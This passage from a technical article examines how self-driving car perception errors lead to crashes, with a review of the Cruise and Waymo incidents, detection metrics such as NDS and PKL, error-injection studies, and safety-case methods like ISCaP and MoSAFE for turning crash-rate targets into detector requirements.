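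Cruise's more serious crash came on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent after the other car struck her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the software commanded it about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle ahead.

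The robotaxi ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software had registered a side impact, and after about a twentieth of a second at a standstill, the car set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Pulling over may be a sensible response to a side impact when nobody is under the car. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, but a side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because the software had detected a wheel slipping.

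The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports their view that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the other car were already consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation after Cruise recalled the software over how it behaved after a collision.

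A Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024 while pulling over at low speed with no passengers on board. Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The crash also required the pole to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the perception system had detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

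Another Waymo recall doesn't fit this pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had presumably recognised the bus, since they stopped for it. The filing also mentions features meant to stop the cars holding up priority vehicles, which suggests a conflict between driving rules. If that was the cause, even perfect perception would not have prevented the error.

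A recall from July 2026 may involve both kinds of fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The NTSB has investigated a Waymo car that struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, but its early account gives no probable cause.

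These cases show that serious errors can occur while every sensor is working, and a hardware failure rate would have counted none of them. Because the cases are a handful of events that drew an investigation or a recall, they cannot show what share of all crashes comes from misinterpretation.

### Does every sensing error matter?

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, argues against judging sensors in isolation. He would count a sensing error as a failure only if it stops the car from following its safety model, such as RSS. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road, for example, does not change what the car needs to do. He also questions whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed in any important sense.

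The safety model can also tolerate some errors. Besides a margin for inaccurate measurements, Weast suggests that when an object's label keeps changing, the model should use worst-case assumptions that hold whatever the object is. In Tempe, the car would have allowed for a pedestrian who kept walking, and it could have started braking while it still had room to stop.

Weast's target is no more than one relevant sensing failure in ten million hours, which he hopes to reach by combining two independent sets of sensors. This figure covers every occasion on which sensing causes the car to break its safety model, whether a device has failed or the software has misread good data, so it is broader than a hardware failure rate. It could support a claim about perception, but engineers cannot calculate it from the reliability of the components. They have to compare what the car perceived with what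 was there, and the result also depends on what the planner did with the information. In the Cruise case, failing to identify the legs beside the car would have done no further harm if the car had stayed where it was.

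## Which perception errors put a car in danger?

Weast's target of one failure in ten million hours counts only sensing errors that make a car break its safety model. To measure a car against such a target, engineers have to separate those errors from harmless ones. The scores researchers normally use to compare perception systems don't separate them.

### What detection scores count

Researchers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws around objects with boxes that annotators have drawn. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU with a real object's box reaches 0.5 or 0.7. Correct detections are true positives (TP), detections without a matching object are false positives (FP), and objects without a matching detection are false negatives (FN). Then

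precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A detector that reports only high-confidence detections will have high precision and low recall. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies. Mean average precision is the mean of this value over all object classes.

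None of these formulas contains a distance or a speed. If a detector finds nine of the ten road users around a car, its recall is 90% whether it missed a van parked 80 metres behind the car or a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. If it places the box for a 4.5-metre car ahead one metre too far away or one metre too near, the IoU is 0.64 in both cases, but only the first error makes the gap look longer than it is.

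### A high score and a crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues searched for perception errors that cause crashes while scoring as well as possible on perception metrics. In the CARLA driving simulator, they edited the list of objects sent to the planner. The search could shift, rotate or delete a vehicle in each frame. The edited list then went through a tracker to one of two planners. They tested five situations, such as overtaking a stationary car or turning left across oncoming traffic.

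The search first deleted every detection of one vehicle for an entire run. If this caused a collision, it shortened the deletion from both ends as long as the car still crashed. It then put detections back at random, with small errors in position and angle, and kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed.

In the left turn, the best attack caused a crash with one miss against 389 correct detections and an average position error of six centimetres. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection score (NDS), a metric from a widely used driving dataset. NDS combines mean average precision with errors in position, orientation and other properties. Most of the crash-causing errors scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a leading detector, achieved on real scenes. The exception was following a car in the same lane, where the best attack took 148 misses against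 327 correct detections and scored 0.81.

The averages don't show when the errors occurred. The errors were concentrated when the two vehicles were close, and some shifted the other vehicle's apparent position step by step, so the tracker followed a false path.

The study proves that a high score doesn't rule out a crash, but it cannot show how often high-scoring errors that cause crashes occur. Sadeghi and colleagues had first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each situation caused no collisions. Randomly changing the errors that caused crashes soon eliminated the crashes while the scores stayed high, so these errors are fairly isolated. But 100 samples without a collision can easily miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, whatever the automated car did.

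### Errors that change the plan

Another approach is to measure how an error affects the planner. Planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed in 2020, compares the probability the planner gives each possible motion in the true scene, p, with the probability it gives that motion in the perceived scene, q. PKL is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible motions. If the planner would stop with 90% probability given the true scene but 10% given the perceived one, stopping contributes about 2.0 to the sum. If the probabilities match, PKL is zero, however many objects perception got wrong. nuScenes has added PKL to its detection benchmark, according to *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022).

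A perception error can be dangerous even if it barely changes the car's plan, though. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a phantom traffic cone that sends the car on a wide but harmless detour. Missing a real cone may change the path only slightly, but the car then hits the cone.

Their own metric takes account of the consequences. It assumes that the planner assigns a utility to every action in every possible scene and picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). Let a* be the best action given the true scene p. For every alternative a, the metric calculates how much of its advantage a* loses when the planner works from the perceived scene q instead:

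Δ(a) = [EU_q(a*) − EU_q(a)] − [EU_p(a*) − EU_p(a)]

The score is the lowest value of Δ(a) over all the alternatives.

In one of the paper's examples, a car two metres wide is driving along the middle of a six-metre-wide road with a cone ahead. Driving on has a penalty of 10 if the car hits the cone and zero otherwise, while braking hard always has a penalty of 5. The cone is actually two to three metres left of centre, so driving on is better by 5. If perception places the cone two metres too far right, in the car's path, driving on looks worse by 5 and the score is −10. If perception places it five metres too far right, near the opposite edge of the road, driving on still looks better by 5 and the score is zero, so the larger error does no harm.

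Li and Yang also tested a car that fails to detect a stationary obstacle while travelling at 14 m/s. With gentle braking, the car needs about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated the failure as worse the closer the obstacle was. Li and Yang's metric rated it as worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the obstacle even if perception had detected it. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the error caused the crash. But braking at 4 m/s² over 20 metres would cut the impact speed from 14 m/s to about 6, so failing to detect the obstacle at that distance may still increase the damage. Whether the metric reflects this depends on how the planner's utility treats impact speed.

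Li and Yang showed ten drivers 258 pairs of scenes and asked which error was worse in each pair. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's metric in 61% of the cases where it disagreed with PKL, and in 82% of those where it disagreed with NDS. The choice of metric also affects development. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, NDS, which measures detection quality, tended to keep rising, but PKL and their own metric, which measure the effect on driving, improved little after the seventh round.

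Both metrics depend on the planner. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and they advise developers to verify the planner before using it to judge perception. For example, a planner that never gave way to cyclists would make every failure to detect a cyclist look harmless.

### Objects that could matter to any planner

Topan and colleagues avoid most of this dependence by working out which objects could be involved in a collision. They illustrate the method with phantom vehicles, which are dangerous because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In their example, a phantom must not make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second.

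The calculation starts from every combination of positions, headings and speeds in which the two vehicles overlap. It works backwards, adding every combination from which some steering and acceleration could lead to an overlap before the car has stopped. This includes cases where the two vehicles steer towards each other. The resulting zone changes shape with their speeds and headings, and a phantom outside it cannot force the car to brake too hard.

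A detector produced 4,644 phantom vehicles on nuScenes data, 35 of them inside the zone. A circle with the car's stopping distance as its radius contained 305 of them but missed some of the 35, because a vehicle heading towards the car can matter from further away.

The method needs a model of how both vehicles can move, and its guarantee holds only if the real car reacts and brakes at least as well as the model assumes. The experiment covered false detections of vehicles in single frames, at speeds of up to 20 m/s (72 km/h), but not missed objects, pedestrians or anything hidden from view. Defining a zone also doesn't establish how accurate perception has to be inside it.

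Two metrics from the University of Tübingen also account for the likely severity of a crash. *EPSM* is new, while *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* dates from a 2020 conference, though its preprint appeared only in December 2025. The older metric uses RSS distances to identify missed objects that could lead to a collision, then lowers the score according to the probable injury. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score was zero because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car might have killed.

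*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) scores each object by multiplying a number for how soon a collision could happen by a number for how badly it could hurt someone. The worst object counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst four times. *EPSM* also adds a score for lane detection, because a missed car in the next lane matters more if the automated car has misjudged where its own lane ends. In a simulated crash at a junction, perception missed the vehicle coming from the left. The safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

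These metrics need no planner, but people have to choose the weights. Both papers describe a score between 0.4 and 0.6 as a "low probability of minor injuries", but the older paper labels that range "good" and the newer one labels it "bad". Neither paper converts a score into an expected number of crashes. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their metric with simulated detectors and say it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

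All the metrics described so far compare perception with the ground truth. They are therefore useful for testing, but a car cannot use them to correct its perception on the road.

### Injecting errors and restoring the truth

Engineers can also change what perception sends to the planner, usually a list of objects, and see whether the car crashes. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests. An open-loop test runs perception on recorded sensor data, so developers can compare many detectors on the same drive. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next, so the test can end in a crash.

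Engineers can change the interface data in two ways. Error injection starts with the true scene and adds a chosen error. Truth substitution starts with the output of real perception and replaces some or all of it with the ground truth. If a simulated drive ended in a crash, engineers can restore a missing pedestrian to the list, change nothing else and run the drive again. This applies a definition that Topan and colleagues cite, in which an error is unsafe if the collision could have been prevented without it. Replacing the entire list tests counterfactual safety, as Miao and colleagues did when they compared the same controllers with true and with learned perception.

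*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment in which perception errors were injected. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, choosing a gap between five vehicles that had priority and were travelling at up to 54 km/h. The researchers ran the simulation 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with one of six types of error. They also varied how likely the error was and whether it flickered or lasted for the whole run.

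Injection roughly tripled the odds of a crash, from a little over one crash in 100 runs to about four. The types of error differed considerably:

| Injected error | Effect on the perceived scene | Odds of a crash compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing vehicle disappears | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Every vehicle within a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide disappears | 4.92 times |
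| Angular drift | Vehicles appear 5 to 25 degrees out of place | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 times |
| Latency | The scene arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | All distances to the junction change by the same random percentage | 1.46 times, possibly by chance |

This ranking applies to only one junction. A drift of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but no drift to the left had a detectable effect. Errors involving the first or second crossing vehicle raised the odds five- or sixfold, while errors involving the third cut them to about a quarter. The planner was also a simple program for choosing gaps. The baseline already included ordinary sensor errors, so the experiment doesn't show how the car would have done with perfect perception.

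Nascimento and colleagues also report that injected errors reduced the average distance to the nearest vehicle, but the figures are hard to accept. For lasting errors, each run had a single chance, between 1% and 50%, of containing an error, so on average only about 18% of these runs should have contained one. The average distance across all of them was 1.73 metres below the baseline of 8.62 metres. For errors alone to cause that drop, they would have had to reduce the distance by about 9.5 metres in each affected run, which is more than the whole baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The crash figures don't have this problem, since the odds of a crash stayed close to the baseline at the lowest error probabilities. But they also include many runs without an error, so they probably understate the danger of an error that does occur. Nascimento and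 colleagues recommend that future studies count the errors that actually occur.

### Why picking good trips gives a different answer

Counting crashes on only the logged trips where perception happened to be right generally gives the wrong estimate of how often a car would crash if its perception were correct. A company with a large store of driving logs might try this to avoid simulation.

Suppose there are 100 scenes, 80 clear and 20 foggy, and perception is correct in all the clear scenes and 5 of the foggy ones. When given the truth, the planner crashes in 8 of the foggy scenes and none of the clear ones, perhaps because other drivers see the car too late. Two of those 8 crashes are in the 5 foggy scenes that perception got right. The crash rate is therefore 2 in 85, or 2.4%, if we select only the scenes with correct perception, but 8 in 100, or 8%, if we give the planner the truth in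 every scene.

The selected scenes are mostly clear because fog makes perception fail. Fog also makes driving harder, so the selection removes most of the scenes that would test the planner. In the notation of causal inference, the company has measured P(crash | perception right), whereas counterfactual safety is about P(crash | do(perception right)), where "do" means intervening to make perception right.

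A company can sometimes correct the estimate it gets from its logs. The car crashes in 2 of the 5 foggy scenes with correct perception, or 40%. If the company applies that rate to all 20 foggy scenes and zero to the 80 clear ones, it gets 8 crashes in 100, the same result as substitution gives. This works only if the 5 foggy scenes are typical of all 20. If perception succeeded in them because the fog was thinner, the estimate will still be too low. The company also has to know about every condition that affects both perception and driving, and have enough logs of each.

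The selected rate is useful for counting the crashes that the real car has while its perception is right, which occur in 2 of the 100 scenes here. Adding the crashes in the 15 scenes with wrong perception gives the total. The selected rate doesn't show how the car would drive if its perception were fixed.

The example treats each scene as a single decision, but on a real drive an error can change what the car sees next. If perception misses a parked van for half a second at 15 m/s, the car is 7.5 metres closer when it detects the van again. With correct perception, the car would have started to slow down, and its cameras would have recorded different images from then on. Engineers therefore cannot measure an error's effect by correcting one frame of a recorded drive and replaying the rest. They need a simulator that produces new sensor data and lets other road users react, and the simulator's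 inaccuracies affect the result.

They also have to decide how long to keep supplying the ground truth. Correcting one frame and then returning to the car's own perception shows what that error did. If they supply the truth throughout, they learn whether the car would have been safe with perfect perception, but not how its planner handles errors. For example, in a rerun of the Tempe crash with perfect perception, the one-second delay in Uber's planner would probably never have been triggered.

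## How is a crash-rate target turned into a requirement on an object detector?

Safety targets for a car are set in crashes or injuries per mile or per hour, while the engineers who train its object detector measure the share of objects it finds. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate the gap with two sample claims from an earlier template for safety cases: that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument connecting the two claims, so it gives no way to work out how many crashes would be prevented if the detector improved to 95%.

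Metrics that account for the planner can rank errors by danger, but a ranking doesn't give a crash rate. To calculate the crash rate, engineers need to know how often the car is in a situation where a missed object could cause a crash, how long the detector would have to miss the object to cause one, and how often it misses objects for that long in those situations.

### Sharing out the risk

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW approached the upper part of this problem for its Personal Pilot L3. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver doesn't have to watch the road. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

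BMW's starting point is that the car must cause fewer injuries than human drivers do in the same conditions. In one example, people driving in such traffic cause 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ an hour. The engineers list the scenarios in which the car could do something dangerous and give each a share of the permitted risk. For a brief event, such as another car cutting in,

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

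where each probability assumes that the events before it have happened.

Suppose fleet data show that once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour, the car ahead steers around a vehicle standing partly in the lane. If the automated car doesn't react, it always hits the vehicle, and one such crash in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, a tenth of the total for human drivers. The car may then fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in two million, so perception has to be at least that reliable.

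Some scenarios need no requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls just in front of such a car 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Even if the car never reacted, this would cause only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries an hour, a rate they accept. In another example, automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unattainable with the planned sensors, so they drop the feature. Each scenario's share of the risk is provisional, and engineers can move risk from one scenario to another as test results come in.

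A developer could instead set one limit on the perception error rate for all driving. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) finds from German highway data that a car needs an error rate below 10⁻⁵ to reach a mean time between failures (MTBF) of a million hours, where a failure is a collision. But a single limit doesn't account for where the errors occur. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure did more harm at intersections when the car was driving slowly, but more harm on open roads when it was driving fast. The study therefore recommends improving perception for fast driving on open roads first.

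According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 tells developers to break a vehicle-level target down into component requirements but is vague about how. They add that ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in road vehicles, assumes this breakdown has already been done. ISO 21448 does include a worked example, which starts from a permitted number of collisions per distance driven due to late or missed detections. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the mathematics of this kind of breakdown as well defined, but warns that overlooked dependencies can invalidate the result.

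A limit of one failure in two million encounters still has to be translated into a requirement on the detector. An encounter lasts several seconds, during which the detector processes dozens of frames, and most encounters with a missed frame end safely.

### From an encounter to a single frame

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso developed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for this part of the argument. Each claim is an upper bound on a probability, and each higher bound is calculated from the bounds one level below. Only the lowest claims depend directly on data. ISCaP uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving something about one component under a stated assumption about the others and justifying that assumption separately. Here the assumption is that everything in the car except the perception component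 works as designed.

The basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern. It combines a driving situation in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash with all the sequences of misperceptions that would produce that behaviour. For example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The pattern contains every sequence of missed or misplaced detections that would make the planner turn in front of an approaching vehicle. For each pattern,

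P(crash) ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is the probability per frame that the situation arises. The misperception rate is the probability that one of the dangerous sequences occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is the probability that a crash follows. Engineers must also show that perception cannot cause a crash in that situation without one of the listed sequences. They then add up the results for all patterns, plus an allowance for patterns nobody thought of.

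That allowance is hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US government list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human crashes apply to automated cars. The Cruise robotaxi that drove off with a woman underneath it gives reason to doubt that assumption, since few human drivers would make that mistake.

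The misperception rate is difficult to measure directly, because a good detector rarely produces a dangerous sequence. ISCaP therefore divides it by "perception-only" conditions, such as glare or the colour of a vehicle. These affect how well the detector works but not what the car needs to do:

misperception rate = sum over conditions of P(dangerous sequence | condition) × P(condition)

Engineers can test the detector separately in each condition and estimate how often each condition occurs from other sources, such as weather records or car sales.

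ISCaP uses a "linking expression" to get from errors in single frames to sequences of errors, and the right expression depends on the condition causing the errors. Rain may disturb the measured position of an oncoming car differently in every frame, whereas an error caused by the car's reflective paint will recur in frame after frame.

### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern in full. A car driving in a city at up to 40 km/h (11.11 m/s) approaches a stopped car. Its detector, PointPillars, finds objects in lidar scans at 10 frames a second. The planner brakes at 2.01 m/s² to stop four metres short of the stopped car, and the maximum possible braking is 2.86 m/s².

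If the stopped car disappears from the perceived scene, the planner releases the brakes and may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². Based on physics and simulation, the shortest such interruption that could cause a crash lasts 0.48 seconds. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. When it ends, the approaching car is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and it needs almost all of that distance to stop.

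At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. But the tracker drops a car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so it takes 9 + 5 = 14 misses to interrupt braking for long enough. The whole approach lasts at most 55 frames.

The team tested the detector on frames from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe on clear summer days. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones, which had more than ten objects within 40 metres. With a margin for sampling error, they set the miss probability per frame, p, at no more than 0.067 in ordinary scenes and 0.110 in crowded ones. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

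Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. At most 97.3% of scenes are ordinary and at most 4.3% are crowded (both figures are upper bounds, so they add up to more than 100%). Weighting the two probabilities accordingly gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach.

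For exposure, the team assumed a stopped car every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame at full speed, so one frame in 450 ends an approach, a probability of 0.0022. They set the crash rate at 1, meaning that every approach with 14 or more misses counts as a crash. The final bound is

0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame

### What the bound is worth

Salay and colleagues give their bound only as a small figure per frame. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound comes to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. The BMW example allowed 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour for one scenario, which is almost seven orders of magnitude lower. Most crashes at city speeds kill nobody, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

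The real crash rate could be much lower, because the calculation uses several cautious assumptions. It assumes that the automated car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, which is more often than in reality, and still covers 40 kilometres in an hour, which it couldn't do if it kept stopping. It also limits braking to 2.86 m/s², whereas Uber's designers allowed 7 m/s². The most cautious choice was to count any 14 misses, even scattered ones, although the tracker loses the stopped car only after nine misses in a row.

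Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them than in ordinary scenes. They dominate because the sample has only 67 crowded frames, which makes the margin for sampling error, 0.065, larger than the miss rate itself. If crowded scenes had the same upper limit on the miss rate as ordinary ones, the final bound would fall to about an eighth of its current value. But even this margin is too small, because the team used a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the detector missed only three of the 67 cars. An exact calculation at the same confidence level raises the limit for crowded scenes from 0.110 to about 0.154, which increases the final bound about sixteenfold.

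The assumption that misses are independent has a far greater effect. Salay and colleagues accept that it fails for unusual cars. If the detector doesn't recognise a car in one frame, it probably won't in the next, because the car still looks much the same. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition causes misses in many frames. The table shows how much the bound depends on the independence assumption. Only the 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ comes from the paper, and the other bounds are new calculations from the paper's miss rates and exposure.

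| How misses occur and which approaches count as crashes | Bound per frame | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently; any approach with at least 14 misses | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 |
| Independently; any approach with at least 9 misses in a row | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Together, so the detector misses the car in every frame of an approach or in none; every approach with misses | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 |

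The bottom row assumes that the car makes 80 approaches an hour and that the detector misses the stopped car throughout about 7% of them. A real car would do better, because its detector recognises most cars in most frames. But if one stopped car in a thousand is so unusual that the detector never recognises it, that alone adds 0.08 crashes an hour, ten times the published bound.

The same calculation can start from the crash-rate target and give a limit for the detector. Suppose this pattern may cause at most 10⁻⁹ crashes an hour. If misses are independent and any 14 of them count as a crash, the detector may miss the car in up to 2.2% of frames. PointPillars missed about 5%, so the requirement looks achievable. If misses occur together, the detector may fail in at most one approach in 80 billion. The requirement therefore has to limit both the miss rate per frame and how often the detector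 misses the same object repeatedly. Engineers can measure repeated misses only on continuous recordings of whole approaches.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the stopped-car argument to YOLOv5, a camera-based detector, using BDD100K, a driving dataset that includes night scenes and bad weather. They kept the same exposure but left out the step from frames to sequences, so every dangerous miss in a single frame counted as a crash. Their bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, equivalent to 18 crashes an hour and more than 2,000 times the original bound.

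A bound this high gives almost no information about the real crash rate. Restoring the missing step wouldn't help, because the limit on the miss rate was 0.23 per frame. Even if misses were independent, a detector with that miss rate would miss the car at least 14 times in about 40% of approaches.

### Working backwards from the crash

ISCaP doesn't provide a systematic way to find the dangerous sequences. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), by two members of the same team, aims to provide one. STEAM is a model of how sequences of errors lead to dangerous behaviour, and MoSAFE is a method for deriving those sequences from the car's design.

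In MoSAFE, engineers start with the dangerous behaviour and work back through the software one component at a time, determining which inputs to each component would produce the dangerous output. Computer scientists call this a weakest precondition, the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a particular result. They normally use it to find inputs that make a program work correctly, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima use it to find inputs that make the car crash.

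In one example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop five metres short. Stopping takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames. If necessary, the car can brake at 8 m/s².

1. At the level of the whole car, the equations of motion show that braking interruptions must add up to at least 1.97 seconds to cause a collision. This relies on a theorem that one long interruption is always worse than several short ones with the same total length. The paper states the theorem without its proof.
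2. The planner fails to brake in exactly those frames in which the tracker reports no vehicle. The dangerous input to the planner is therefore a missing vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames.
3. The tracker can cover up the detector's misses, but it never adds any. A collision therefore requires the detector to have missed the vehicle in at least 19 frames.

The requirement limits the detector's probability of 19 or more misses in 150 frames. It is stricter than necessary because the tracker would compensate for some of those misses.

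Unlike the ISCaP example, this one distinguishes crashes by severity. A crash falls into the worst of the four injury classes only if the car hits the vehicle at more than 10.3 m/s, which takes more than 3.57 seconds of interrupted braking. Developers can therefore set a stricter limit on the longer sequences.

The method also covers errors other than misses. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner keeps recalculating and brakes harder towards the end. If it brakes 50% less than it should, it overshoots by less than two metres and still stops safely. Braking depends on the square of the car's speed, so underestimating the speed by 29% halves the braking. The car can therefore tolerate a large constant error in its speed estimate, but not two seconds without detecting the vehicle ahead.

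Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked a version of the model against a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. With the simulated car's parameters and an approach lasting 56 frames, the model predicted that up to 16 misses would be safe if the tracker had already picked up the stationary vehicle. They then made the detector miss the vehicle for 23 to 27 frames in a row, at the worst moment, and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 misses, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The model was too pessimistic mainly because it assumed full acceleration whenever the vehicle disappeared.

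The safety argument uses the simulated threshold of 24, not the 17 that follows from the model. The evidence for 24 is weaker, since 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3%. If misses are independent and p is 0.067, as in the ISCaP example, raising the threshold from 17 to 24 makes a dangerous approach more than a million times less likely, but it makes almost no difference if misses occur together.

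Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six driving scenarios, including a vehicle merging in front and a junction where the car has to give way. Engineers can work backwards from the crash-rate target only through conventional software. The detector is a neural network, so there they have to return to testing in different conditions, as in ISCaP. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that engineers don't need to know why the detector fails, provided they measure how often it produces a dangerous sequence of outputs in each set of conditions.

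### When the detector or the planner changes

Developers retrain detectors often, and updating an ISCaP safety case after retraining takes relatively little work. The claims stay the same, so engineers only need to run the new detector on the same test frames, replace the miss rates, and recalculate the higher-level bounds. The requirements MoSAFE derives don't change either. BMW records the sensor data from its test-track experiments so that it can run new software on them without repeating the drives.

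If a team tests twenty detectors on the same 67 crowded frames and keeps the best one, its score on those frames will probably be better than its performance on the road. Retraining can also change how misses cluster. A new detector might have a lower overall miss rate but fail completely on one type of vehicle, in which case the linking expression would no longer be valid.

Salvi and colleagues use an algorithm to find the perception-only conditions rather than choosing them in advance. It groups images by weather, time of day, brightness and similar properties, and learns in which groups the detector is unreliable. They found ten groups and excluded two from the operational design domain, one of them a type of dark city street at night. After retraining, the algorithm can update the groups from new examples. This adds a further complication because the conditions in the argument may change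 as well as the miss rates, and a safety expert has to review the argument again.

A change to the planner affects more of the argument. In the stopped-car case, if the planner brakes later and harder, at 2.5 m/s² instead of 2.01, the same physics gives a shortest dangerous interruption of about 0.3 seconds, or three frames, so 12 misses are enough and the approach lasts only 44 frames. Exposure can change too, for example if a new planner avoids busy roads because the detector does badly there. With MoSAFE, engineers have to repeat the derivation from the planner backwards and rerun the simulations.

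The software between the detector and the planner matters just as much. Suppose developers shorten the tracker's memory from nine frames to four so that phantom objects disappear sooner. Nine misses would then be enough to cause a crash. In ordinary scenes, the same detector has about a 1% chance of missing that many times in one approach, roughly 900 times the original figure. A supplier that sells one detector to two carmakers may therefore have to meet two very different requirements.

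## How can a safety proof state and use a bound on perception error?

A limit on how often a detector misses an object can support an estimate of the crash rate, but a proof that a car never leaves its lane needs a limit on how large the perception errors can be. Assume-guarantee reasoning provides the rules for using such a limit. Its basic statement is a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P.

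### Keeping a car in its lane

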